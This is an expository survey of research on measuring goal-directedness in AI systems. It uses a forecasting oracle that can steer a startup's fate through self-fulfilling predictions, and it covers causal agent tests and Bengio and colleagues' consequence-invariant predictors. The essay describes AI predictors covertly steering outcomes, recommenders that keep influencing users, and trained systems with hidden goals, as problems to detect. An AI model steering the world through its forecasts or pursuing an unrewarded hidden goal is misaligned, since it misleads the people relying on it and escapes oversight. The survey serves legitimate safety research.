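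At the extreme, utility could depend on the system's own outputs. Every consistent rule would then get the maximum score, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us very little. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns, the score may be too low. The paper therefore recommends treating MEG as evidence about goal-directedness relative to the chosen variables, and not taking a low score as proof that the system has no goal.

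The paper's theorem on intermediate steps implies that if the forecast affects the startup's success only by changing how much money investors provide, the oracle must score at least as high for some goal about money as for any goal about success. An investigator can therefore detect steering by watching the money, without waiting to see whether the company survives. But the score for money can't show whether the oracle favours money for its own sake.

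The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which a simulated agent had to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blew it towards the edge. When the share of random moves rose from 10% to 50%, MEG for the true reward fell from 2.4 to 0.20. The highest score a neural network found over many possible rewards fell from 26.1 to 2.9.

A second experiment used agents that always moved optimally, and made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to four. MEG for the true reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, since reaching a large target is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The score was even lower with three squares, at 16.8. The best score over many possible rewards stayed between 32 and 36. The agents always headed for the nearest part of the goal, so a narrower goal that included only those squares explained their behaviour better than the reward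 they had optimized.

The search over many rewards can stop before it finds the best candidate, so its result is only a lower bound. For a one-square goal, it found a best score of 34.3, below the 37.8 for the true reward. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* also notes that the calculation requires an investigator to run different behaviours in the environment, not just watch one, and that it may be impractical in large environments. Two almost identical systems can also get very different scores if one early difference takes them to different places. The paper suggests that testing a system under changed conditions could separate real goals from accidental ones, as a causal definition of agents tries to do.

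### Whether goals depend on the observer

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They think a score measures how well a system fits the observer's model rather than a property of the system itself.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections concern cases where the goal is out of reach. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses the example of a mouse that moves left or right to find cheese. They remove the cheese, so wandering about is as optimal as any other path. In another version, both directions lead into a black hole. The corresponding case for the oracle is a founder whose investors ignore its forecasts. MEG gives every behaviour a score of zero in these cases, but Rajcic and Søgaard object that zero is also the highest possible score, so strictly speaking every behaviour is equally goal-directed.

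This objection is much weaker if MEG measures evidence of a preference. When nobody reads the forecasts of an oracle that favours success, the forecasts provide no evidence of that preference, so a score of zero is correct. That score doesn't imply that the oracle has no preference.

Deciding how finely to describe a goal is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. An oracle that announces 0.9 to ten founders could favour successful startups, large investments, grateful customers or a good reputation for its developers. If all four goals favour the same picks for all ten founders, no calculation on those picks can tell the goals apart. An investigator can look for founders for whom the goals favour different picks, such as one whose success would embarrass the developers, but whatever the result, the goal could still be described more finely.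 Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can specify goals precisely enough outside toy examples.

They also object that the standard models contain only one decision-maker, in a world that doesn't respond strategically. They add a second mouse that competes for the same cheese and watches the first. When one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Two oracles forecasting the same startup would face a similar problem, since the best forecast for each could depend on what it expected the other to announce. Game theory offers methods for such cases, but the amount of calculation grows very quickly with the number of possible strategies.

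In their view, looking inside the system doesn't avoid these problems, because different internal mechanisms can pursue the same goal. A goal may also depend on facts outside the system. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing cheese.

To support this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that networks don't encode goals directly, though they admit that a different program might have done better. The test is also narrow, because it used raw weights and because sorting data points is a goal only in a weak sense.

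Xu and Rivera trained copies of the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or piece of a word), and others on only one or ten tokens chosen at random. A classifier trained on activations, the numbers a network computes as it processes an input, could usually tell these copies apart, even when their training had used a different set of problems. But as Rajcic and Søgaard point out in their criticism of this work, sparse feedback is only a stand-in for having a goal. The classifier may therefore have detected how the copies were trained rather than whether they had a goal.

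Orseau and colleagues would accept much of this criticism, since they call their result a subjective probability that depends on what the observer already knows. Two other papers go further. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies "as-if" agency, or when we can consistently treat a system as if it had beliefs and goals. It reports that the formal conditions for treating a system as if it updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule are relatively weak. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) adds that we can generally interpret one system as an agent in many ways, and questions whether anyone can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

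Some answers are still better than others, even though they depend on the observer in this way. Once two people agree on the candidate descriptions and the error rate, they can both check that the picks give a ratio of 6,561 to 1. They may still have different priors, but evidence can outweigh the difference. At an error rate of 10%, each pick that fits the goal and not the baseline rule provides about 3.2 bits of evidence for the goal, so four such picks are enough to offset a 10-bit disagreement. This doesn't work if they disagree about which descriptions belong on the list.

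Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful if people state the assumptions and choose suitable settings. For safety, they would rather place systems in realistic simulations with other agents and watch for persistence and harm, without first deciding which goals the systems have. They recognize that a simulation may become irrelevant as people find new uses for the systems. Even so, a founder needs to know which forecasts the oracle gives to people like her, and a simulation would show her.

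### Separating effort from ability

The measures so far treat a failure to reach a goal as weak pursuit of it, when the system may simply lack the ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available abilities for a given goal, and calculate it as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result).

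Suppose the oracle picks success 80% of the time, so the founders' average chance of success is 0.74. Choosing randomly between the 0.1 and 0.9 forecasts would give 0.5, and always choosing the higher one would give 0.9. If the oracle can always identify the better forecast for a founder, its score is 0.24/0.4, or 0.6. If it can identify the better forecast only 80% of the time, even when that is its only task, then 0.74 is the best it can do and its score is 1. MEG is 0.193 in both cases. Under Everitt and colleagues' formula, an oracle that could always identify the better forecast and always picked failure would score −1.

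The experimenters tested eight language models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Each block was between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and the model could measure it any number of times, with a typical error of 10% each time. To find out how well the model could measure, the experimenters had it estimate one block's height in a separate task. They then simulated which blocks it would have chosen if it had measured that well during the building task.

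In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, build such towers while random errors and distractions interfered, or do all of this without knowing the heights in advance. Each model made 30 attempts at every task with three, four and five blocks.

Most models didn't make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on the tasks that involved measuring, but the difference was too small to be certain. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure again, and went ahead without doing so. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to bring out its full abilities.

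The models ranked similarly across the tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Ranking them by results gave a different order. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified tower when that was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they first had to decide what to build.

The method assumes that models try harder on short tasks than on long ones. If a model is also careless when measuring a single block, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. The models tested are also old by now. The experimenters tried some models that reason at length before answering, but those often invented the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

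### Goals, beliefs and a useless key

Even a capable system with a clear goal can choose badly if its beliefs are false. An oracle that favours success might announce 0.1 because it is wrong about how investors will react. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, therefore looked for a model's beliefs as well as its goal. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to navigate grids ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, with the whole grid visible as text.

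In one set of results, the share of moves that lay on a shortest path fell from 97.3% in the smallest grids to 78.7% in the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the model wasn't just following a habit such as moving right.

They then trained small networks called probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70% to 75% of the squares correctly. It placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many errors come from the model's imprecise representation of the grid, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

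That conclusion is tentative. Several moves can be equally good from the same square, so some wrong moves would match the reconstructed grid by luck. Overall, the real grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. The reconstruction did better when the probe could output several possible positions for the model and the goal, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as correct. Changing the activations in a single layer didn't alter the model's moves, so the experiment doesn't establish that the reconstructed grid was guiding them.

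Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door and the key was useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of attempts.

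This last test resembles the founder's problem because the task favours neither route, just as squared error favours neither 0.1 nor 0.9. "It wants keys" predicts the model's choice between the routes better than chance does. But a strong desire for keys would also predict that the model picks one up more often than the observed 17% of the time when there is no door. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that its instructions don't fully suppress the association. This explanation describes a mechanism, and it fits a pull that often breaks a tie but seldom causes a detour.

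## Testing whether the pick depends on its consequences

The measures so far score what an oracle announced, but they don't show what it would have announced if its forecasts had affected the founder differently. A system can produce a good result by accident. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock reduces the flow of water well, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

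They therefore define agents as systems that would change their policy (their way of choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximize profit is an agent because it would charge something else if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

This definition works for very simple choices, which cause trouble for Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths. If an oracle makes a single choice between 0.1 and 0.9, one bit describes it, and no goal can make that description much shorter. But we can still ask whether the oracle would have chosen differently in other circumstances.

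### A mouse on ice

Kenton and colleagues explain their test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

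In a causal graph of this situation, one arrow runs from the mouse's choice to its position, and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each of the three, which specifies how it comes about. These are the mouse's decision rule for the choice, how slippery the ice is for the position, and where the cheese tends to be for the reward.

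The investigator changes one mechanism at a time, holds the others fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes. If the cheese is moved so that it is usually on the left, the mouse starts choosing left. If the ice is instead made so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, the mouse again starts choosing left, because that now tends to take it to the right, where the cheese usually is. The investigator therefore draws an arrow to the decision rule from both the mechanism that places the cheese and the mechanism that determines where the mouse ends up.

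Further changes separate the mouse's goal from the means to it. If the mouse is equally likely to get the cheese wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to the ice, so its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The mouse's response to the location of the cheese doesn't depend on any later effect in the graph, but that response stops if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow with both these properties terminal. This arrow identifies the choice as a decision and the cheese as the goal.

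The mouse has to know about each change, for instance from repeated trials. If someone secretly moves the cheese just before a single trial, the mouse will go the wrong way whatever its goal is. An oracle that keeps announcing the same forecast after investors change may likewise lack information about the change.

### Changing how investors react

If the oracle learns that investors react to forecasts differently than it had assumed, any search for self-consistent forecasts gives new results, even if the oracle then picks one of them at random. This suggests that the oracle aims to be accurate.

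However, adapting to investors doesn't show that the oracle is trying to influence them. A weather forecaster also changes its forecasts when the climate changes, although the forecasts have no effect on the rain. If investors stopped reading the oracle's forecasts, it would announce the baseline of 0.4, and if the startup's prospects then improved to 0.5, it would announce 0.5. The oracle would make that change even though its forecast couldn't affect the startup, so the change can't be a way of bringing about success.

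To check for a goal of accuracy, an investigator would also have to change how the forecast is graded. An oracle trained to minimize its score would give different answers if its developers retrained it with another scoring rule, while a program written to solve g(p) = p would give the same answers.

If accuracy is the oracle's only goal, 0.1 and 0.9 are tied. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure recovers the correct graph under several assumptions, one of which is that an agent always breaks ties between equally good decision rules in the same order. This assumption keeps an arbitrary switch between tied rules from looking like a response to something. But for this oracle, the tie-breaking order is the selection rule, so the procedure can identify accuracy as the goal without revealing why the oracle picks success or failure.

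### Changing what follows from success

To test whether the oracle has a goal about the startup, an investigator has to keep the reaction function fixed and change the consequences of success. Suppose a successful startup would create jobs in the founder's town, and the oracle announces 0.9. The investigator then tells the oracle that success would now destroy jobs, while investors, who care only about profit, react as before. The self-consistent forecasts are still 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. An oracle that favours success for the sake of jobs should switch to 0.1. The highest-number, lowest-uncertainty and baseline rules don't depend on what happens to jobs, so an oracle following any of them will still pick 0.9.

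An oracle that values success for its own sake would also keep announcing 0.9. To detect that goal, the investigator has to change whether the larger or the smaller number makes success more likely. Changing the investors can't do this while the founder keeps asking about success, because a self-consistent forecast of success equals the chance of success, so the larger number always comes with the better prospects. If the founder asks about failure instead, the larger number comes with the worse prospects, and an oracle that wants success has to start announcing the smaller one.

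### Who does the adapting

Whether something passes the test can depend on whether we include the process that created it. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. But designers who knew about the cooler would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues likewise don't generally count a trained policy as an agent once its training has finished, but they do count the training process.

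The programmer is in the same position as the thermostat's designers. She told her program to print the largest self-consistent number because she wanted startups to flourish. If she learned that founders would ask about bankruptcy, she would change "largest" to "smallest". She and her program together adapt for the sake of the startups, but the program doesn't do so alone. A more capable oracle might adapt without being rewritten or retrained, if it can read a description of the new circumstances along with the question.

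The result also depends on which variables the investigator includes. If the graph leaves out the real goal, the procedure may label one of the goal's causes as the goal instead. For example, if an oracle picks forecasts for their effect on jobs but the graph ends at the startup's success, that success would look like the goal.

Dividing a system into parts can also hide what it does. Reinforcement learning trains systems by reward. In a common design, a "critic" estimates how much reward each action will bring, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest estimate. The actor responds to changes in the world only when the critic's estimates change. Kenton and colleagues show that modeling the actor as a mere mechanism leads the standard analysis to imply, wrongly, that the system isn't trying to influence the world. An investigator who tested only the part of an oracle that prints the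 answer could make a similar mistake.

The causal test can also expose an influence that designers thought they had removed. One proposal for preventing recommender systems from manipulating people is to train them on the clicks predicted by a model of each user, instead of actual clicks. But developers usually build such models from past clicks, so if people reacted differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks would change, and so would the recommender's policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the recommender could still be influencing people in a goal-directed way. The same would apply to an oracle trained on simulated investors if its developers built the simulation from records of how real investors reacted to forecasts.

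### Asking about the opposite event

The rewording test needs only two questions, one about an event and one about its opposite. Suppose the stable self-consistent forecasts of the event are 0.3 and 0.9, with an unstable one at 0.6. The stable forecasts of the opposite event are then 0.7 and 0.1. In both cases, the forecaster is choosing between the same two worlds, one where the original event has a 30% chance and one where it has a 90% chance.

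| Selection rule | Forecast for the event | Forecast for its opposite | Resulting chance of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-number | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9, then 0.3 |
| Lowest-uncertainty | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 both times |
| Preferred-outcome (the event) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 both times |
| Baseline, starting from 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 both times |

The highest-number rule makes whichever event the question names more likely, so the two wordings lead to opposite worlds. The rule therefore can't amount to a stable preference for either event. The lowest-uncertainty rule leads to the same world under both wordings because it tracks how predictable the event is. Predictability doesn't depend on the wording, since 0.1 is as close to 0 as 0.9 is to 1.

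Passing the test doesn't establish that the oracle has a goal about the event, because three quite different rules pass. An investigator can separate them by moving the upper forecast from 0.9 to 0.65. Under the lowest-uncertainty rule, the oracle now picks 0.3, which is closer to 0 than 0.65 is to 1, while an oracle that favours the event picks 0.65. The baseline rule still leads to 0.3, but in the original question it would switch to 0.9 if the baseline rose from 0.4 to 0.7. The baseline doesn't affect the other two rules.

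The test assumes that people react to a 10% chance of failure as they would to a 90% chance of success. If the wording affects them, the self-consistent forecasts of failure won't mirror those of success, and the pick may change because people react differently to the two wordings. The investigator would have to measure the reaction to each wording separately.

### Futures that the prior cannot tell apart

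These tests check a finished system for a dependence on consequences. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to design Scientist AI without that dependence. They want the predictor to approximate a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that results from updating a prior on a fixed body of data. They also want to describe mathematically what it means for a predictor to have no stake in the effects of its forecasts.

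Their description relies on shuffles. Each possible world has a prior probability. A shuffle σ pairs each world with another (or with itself), leaves everything in the past unchanged, and preserves the prior probability of every set of worlds. For example, a shuffle can swap heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss tomorrow. The swap isn't allowed if the coin is biased, because it would exchange a likely future for an unlikely one.

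Let Q(y | x) be the probability that a predictor gives to statement y when x is true. The predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x)

for every shuffle σ and every question it can answer. In other words, if the prior can't tell two futures apart, the predictor must treat them alike.

A training objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a predictor and its shuffled version the same score. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to turn predictor A into predictor B as to turn the shuffled version of A into the shuffled version of B.

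The Bayesian posterior always has this property. If P₀ is the prior and D is the data, the posterior probability of σy given σx is

P₀(σy, σx, D) / P₀(σx, D).

The data D are in the past, so the shuffle leaves them unchanged. The numerator and denominator are therefore prior probabilities of shuffled sets of worlds. Shuffles preserve those probabilities, so the fraction equals P₀(y, x, D) / P₀(x, D), which is the posterior probability of y given x. Consequence invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a predictor that answers 0.5 to everything is also consequence-invariant.

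A simplified version of the founder's case shows what the property excludes. Suppose the prior gives the oracle an equal chance of announcing 0.1 or 0.9, and the only other thing that matters is whether the startup succeeds. The prior probability that the oracle announces 0.9 and the startup succeeds is 0.45, as is the probability that it announces 0.1 and the startup fails. The other two combinations each have probability 0.05. Swapping success with failure and 0.9 with 0.1 leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the swap is a shuffle.

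A consequence-invariant predictor must then assign success and failure a probability of 0.5 each. It can still assign success a 90% chance *if* the oracle announces 0.9. But it can't give the founder 0.1 or 0.9 as its forecast, because either would assign the two outcomes different probabilities. Something else has to choose between those forecasts, and Bengio and colleagues use audited code outside the predictor to do so.

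The argument depends on an exact symmetry. If the upper self-consistent forecast were 0.95, success after that announcement would have a prior probability of 0.475, and the swap would no longer preserve the prior.

### A walk that forecasts can push

Bengio and colleagues' main example uses repeated forecasts, which give a predictor many opportunities to steer. A marker starts at 0 on a line of whole numbers and moves one place left or right at each step. Before each step, the predictor announces the probability of a move to the right. The actual probability can't go below 1/4 or above 3/4, but within that range it equals whatever the predictor announces, so every forecast in the range is self-consistent.

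A predictor with the goal of keeping the marker near 5 could announce 0.75 whenever the marker was to the left of 5 and 0.25 whenever it was to the right. Starting from 0, the marker would move half a place towards 5 per step on average, reach it after about ten steps, and then stay nearby. Every forecast would be correct, so checking the forecasts against the results wouldn't reveal the goal.

Consequence-invariance rules this out by means of a mirror. Consider the shuffle that reverses all the future random events and replaces every announced probability q with 1 − q. Each path to the right becomes an equally likely path to the left, provided that the prior treats all possible announcements as equally likely. A consequence-invariant predictor must therefore give a step to the right from position z the same probability as a step to the left from −z. If b(z) is the amount by which its forecast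 of a step to the right exceeds 1/2, then

b(−z) = −b(z).

At position 0, this means that b must be 0, so the forecast must be 1/2. The predictor that steers towards 5 breaks this rule because it forecasts 0.75 at 0. It also breaks the rule by forecasting 0.75 at both 3 and −3, because a consequence-invariant predictor that forecasts 0.75 at 3 must forecast 0.25 at −3.

| Where the forecasts push the marker | At −7 | At −3 | At 0 | At 3 | At 7 | Consequence-invariant? |
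|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Towards 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Towards 5 or −5, whichever is nearer | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

The last row follows from the same equation. A predictor can push the marker towards 5 from one side if it pushes equally hard towards −5 from the other. Where the marker ends up then depends on chance, but the predictor still has a large effect on the world.

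Bengio and colleagues point out that a target at the centre of the symmetry isn't excluded, as the middle row shows. Another limit is that the result depends on the prior. Suppose the prior gives probability 1 to the predictor announcing 0.75 to the left of 5 and 0.25 to the right of it. Mirroring those announcements would turn a certain future into an impossible one, so the mirroring isn't a shuffle. The posterior is the predictor that steers towards 5, and like every posterior it counts as consequence-invariant. They conclude that any definition the Bayesian posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way.

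The other example avoids the assumption about announcements. A marker moves around a ring, and a random draw after deployment decides where it starts. Rotating the ring is a shuffle that changes only random events, so no position is special, and a consequence-invariant predictor can't drive the marker towards any particular one. But this symmetry doesn't rule out a predictor that pushes the marker clockwise from every position.

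The protection also depends on how many symmetries the world has and on whether the predictor's language can express them. Bengio and colleagues call this a critical caveat but do not analyse it. It matters for the founder because success and failure usually have different prior probabilities and different effects on everything that follows, so for a real startup there may be no shuffle that exchanges them.

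### A taste for predictable worlds

A preference for predictable worlds seems able to pass the test for the same reason as a target at the centre. The mirror moves 5 to −5 but leaves 0 in place. Similarly, a shuffle can change which future happens but can't make a predictable future unpredictable, because it preserves probabilities. This is an inference from the definition, and Bengio and colleagues don't state it.

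For example, if the predictor always announces 0.5, the marker on the line wanders freely, and after 100 steps it is within two places of 0 about 24% of the time. If the predictor pushes the marker towards 0 as hard as it can, the figure rises to about 96%. This makes the marker's position much easier to forecast, but the predictor is still consequence-invariant.

The same thing can happen without a central target. A predictor could compute the posterior probability of each event and then double its distance from 1/2, so that 0.6 becomes 0.7. The posterior is the same for a question and its shuffled version, so the predictor's forecast is also the same for both, which makes the predictor consequence-invariant. If people's reactions make the exaggerated forecast accurate, the event becomes more predictable.

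A training objective could also have this bias. Suppose it rewards confident answers and gives every question the same weight as its shuffled versions. Shuffling a predictor changes which question gets which answer but not how confident the answers are, so the score stays the same and the objective counts as consequence-invariant.

Scientist AI has other protections against this. Bengio and colleagues require an objective that only the exact posterior minimizes, so a fully trained predictor would report 0.6 rather than 0.7. They also forbid any training signal that rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. Consequence-invariance alone doesn't provide these protections. Even an exact posterior doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast to announce, so a lowest-uncertainty rule could still favour predictable worlds.

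### Training without a reward, and a system without a goal

Bengio and colleagues' ban on rewarding consequences also bars developers from keeping one version of a predictor over another because its forecasts worked out better after release. Developers may use later observations only as ordinary data in a future training run. To keep questions about the future from distorting what the predictor learns about the past, Bengio and colleagues suggest training the two parts separately, with a stop-gradient between them. They haven't yet shown that this satisfies their formal definition.

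They argue that an objective that favours particular outcomes violates the definition of consequence invariance. Suppose outcomes A and B have the same prior probability and two predictors are equally accurate, but the objective gives one predictor a better score because its forecasts lead to A instead of B. After a shuffle that swaps A and B, the objective should give the other predictor the better score. A consequence-invariant objective can't do this, because it has to score each predictor the same before and after the shuffle. The argument doesn't apply to an objective that favours predictable outcomes, since no shuffle swaps a predictable outcome with an unpredictable one.

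Even if training never rewards consequences, the trained predictor may still favour some of them. Neural networks start training with random settings, so a new predictor will almost certainly treat some equivalent futures differently by chance. Bengio and colleagues don't expect the predictor itself to be consequence-invariant during training, and they require this only of the training process. Such a process has to treat a predictor that leans towards 5 and one that leans towards −5 in mirror-image ways, but it doesn't have to remove the lean from either.

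A trained system might also contain its own search process, with a goal that nobody rewarded. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that causing serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which they expect to be rare among predictors with similar training scores. That is a separate argument about how likely a dangerous goal is. Consequence-invariance supports it only by removing one reason for training to favour such a goal.

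The thermostat's makers had a purpose, but the finished device doesn't adapt when the effects of its actions change. Conversely, a predictor could come from a training process with no preference among outcomes and still adapt its forecasts to bring about a particular outcome. Knowing how developers trained an oracle therefore can't replace testing the oracle itself.

In the example of the town's jobs, an investigator can test this by telling the trained oracle that success would now destroy jobs, keeping the investors' reactions the same, and seeing whether its forecast moves from 0.9 to 0.1. If the forecast moves reliably, and doesn't move when irrelevant details change, the oracle's pick depends on what happens to the town, whatever its training rewarded. If the forecast doesn't move, the investigator should ask the oracle how many jobs the town would lose, because an oracle that hadn't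 understood the change would give the same forecast as one whose pick doesn't depend on jobs.

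## Testing whether the picks are consistent across contexts

If an oracle switches its forecast from 0.9 to 0.1 when told that success would destroy jobs, a single preference explains both picks. With a longer record of picks, an investigator can check whether one preference explains them all. Economists run the same check on shoppers' choices, and they have worked out exactly when a set of choices fits a single ranking of the options.

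### Choices from menus

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, define a choice function as a rule that picks exactly one option from any non-empty set. An oracle's options are self-consistent forecasts, and the menu is the set of forecasts available for a particular question. The founder's menu is {0.1, 0.8, 0.9}, and founders whose investors react differently have other menus. If the developers have written the selection rule as separate code, an investigator can also give that code a shorter list and see what it returns.

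A choice function is rationalizable if a single ranking puts the pick from each menu above every other option on that menu. The pick can't be tied for best, because a ranking that treated all options as equal would then fit any picks.

One condition decides whether such a ranking exists. Suppose the oracle picks x from a menu A, and B is a smaller menu that still contains x. The oracle must then pick x from B as well. If c(A) is the pick from A, the condition is

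if B ⊂ A and c(A) ∈ B, then c(B) = c(A).

The statistician Herman Chernoff stated a version of this in 1954, the economist Kenneth Arrow connected it with rankings in 1959, and Amartya Sen later named it property α. It is also called "independence of irrelevant alternatives", and *Theory Choice_Functions*, part of an archive of machine-checked proofs, treats these as names for the same condition.

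Any choice function that follows a ranking satisfies α, because the best option on a menu is still the best on any smaller menu that contains it. To prove the converse, suppose the oracle's picks satisfy α on all finite menus, and say that x beats y if the oracle picks x from {x, y}. The oracle picks exactly one forecast from each pair, so exactly one beats the other.

Suppose x beats y and y beats z. The oracle can't pick y from {x, y, z}, because by α it would then have to pick y from {x, y}. It can't pick z either, because it would then have to pick z from {y, z}. It must therefore pick x, and by α it also picks x from {x, z}. So x beats z, which means "beats" puts the forecasts in a consistent order.

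If the oracle picks x from a menu, α requires it to pick x when the choice is only between x and any one other forecast on that menu. So x ranks above every other forecast on the menu, and the ranking explains the pick.

This condition is demanding when there are more than a few options. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, there are 24 possible choice functions for three options, and six of them fit a ranking. For four options there are 20,736, of which 24 fit, or one in 864. For five options, about one in 2.6 billion fits. An oracle's picks would be very unlikely to satisfy α on many overlapping menus by chance.

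### Rules that fit a ranking and rules that don't

The highest-number rule satisfies α, since it ranks forecasts by size. But suppose one designer wants to avoid extremes and tells the oracle to announce the middle forecast, or the lower of the two middle ones if the menu has an even number of forecasts. Another, worried about excessive optimism, tells it to announce the second-highest.

| Selection rule | From {0.1, 0.8, 0.9} | From {0.1, 0.8} | From {0.8, 0.9} | Fits a ranking of forecasts? |
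|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-number | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Lowest-uncertainty, with ties going to the lower forecast | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Middle forecast | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |
| Second-highest forecast | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | No |

Under either cautious rule, the oracle picks 0.8 from the full menu but 0.1 from {0.1, 0.8}. A ranking that produced both picks would have to place each of these forecasts above the other.

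The lowest-uncertainty rule needs a fixed way of breaking ties if a choice function must return a single option, but economists also allow choice functions that return several. *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) restates Sen's result that such a function fits a preference relation exactly when it satisfies both α and a second condition, γ. Under γ, an option picked from each of two menus must also be among the picks from the two menus combined. The lowest-uncertainty rule satisfies both conditions if it returns both 0.1 and 0.9 when they tie. The random rule also satisfies both if we treat it as returning the whole menu, but the only ranking that fits it then is one that places all forecasts equal.

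A more basic problem with the baseline rule is that its pick can change even when the menu stays the same. From {0.1, 0.8, 0.9}, it picks 0.1 if the baseline is 0.4 and 0.9 if the baseline is 0.85. No ranking of the forecasts alone can explain both picks.

Holding the baseline at 0.4 doesn't make the picks consistent. Suppose one founder's self-consistent forecasts are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. If her reaction function rises throughout and crosses the diagonal at each of them, the stable forecasts are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, so updating from 0.4 leads down to 0.3. Another founder's self-consistent forecasts are only 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9. For her, 0.3 is the unstable threshold between the other two, and updating from 0.4 leads up to 0.9. The rule picks 0.3 from the longer menu but not from the shorter one, which violates α. This happens because a forecast's stability depends on which other forecasts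 are self-consistent.

### Describing the options more finely

We can always find a ranking that fits the oracle's pick from a single menu by putting that pick at the top. We can also find one that fits its picks from any number of menus if we may describe the options as finely as we like. Osborne and Rubinstein do this for the middle rule. If the options are positions on the menu instead of forecasts, every pick fits a ranking that puts the middle first, then one place to the left, then one place to the right, and so on.

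The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah describes an extreme case of this in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). He considers a system whose action we know for every possible history, and defines a utility function that equals 1 when the system takes that action and 0 otherwise. The system maximizes this function perfectly. For an oracle that follows the baseline rule, the function equals 1 when the oracle announces 0.1 at a baseline of 0.4 or 0.9 at a baseline of 0.85. An oracle that printed digits of pi would also perfectly maximize a utility function defined this way from its own behavior.

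The same move appears in philosophical debates about rational choice. Wolfgang Schwarz observes that apparent violations of expected utility theory disappear if we distinguish outcomes finely enough, for instance by treating $1,000 won in a gamble as a different outcome from $1,000 received for certain.

We can't simply ban the move, because it is sometimes right. Osborne and Rubinstein repeat a story from the 1950s about a man in an unfamiliar restaurant. He is offered salmon or a more expensive steak and chooses salmon. The waiter returns to say that snails and frog's legs are also available. The man detests both but changes his order to steak. His choices violate α, yet they make sense if he takes the longer menu as a sign of a good kitchen. He ranks good steak above salmon and salmon above bad steak.

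Besides explaining his two orders, this explanation predicts that he would have ordered steak from the short menu if a friend had told him the kitchen was excellent. Shah's utility function makes no such prediction, because we have to put the system's action in each new situation into the function before we can use it to tell what the system prefers there.

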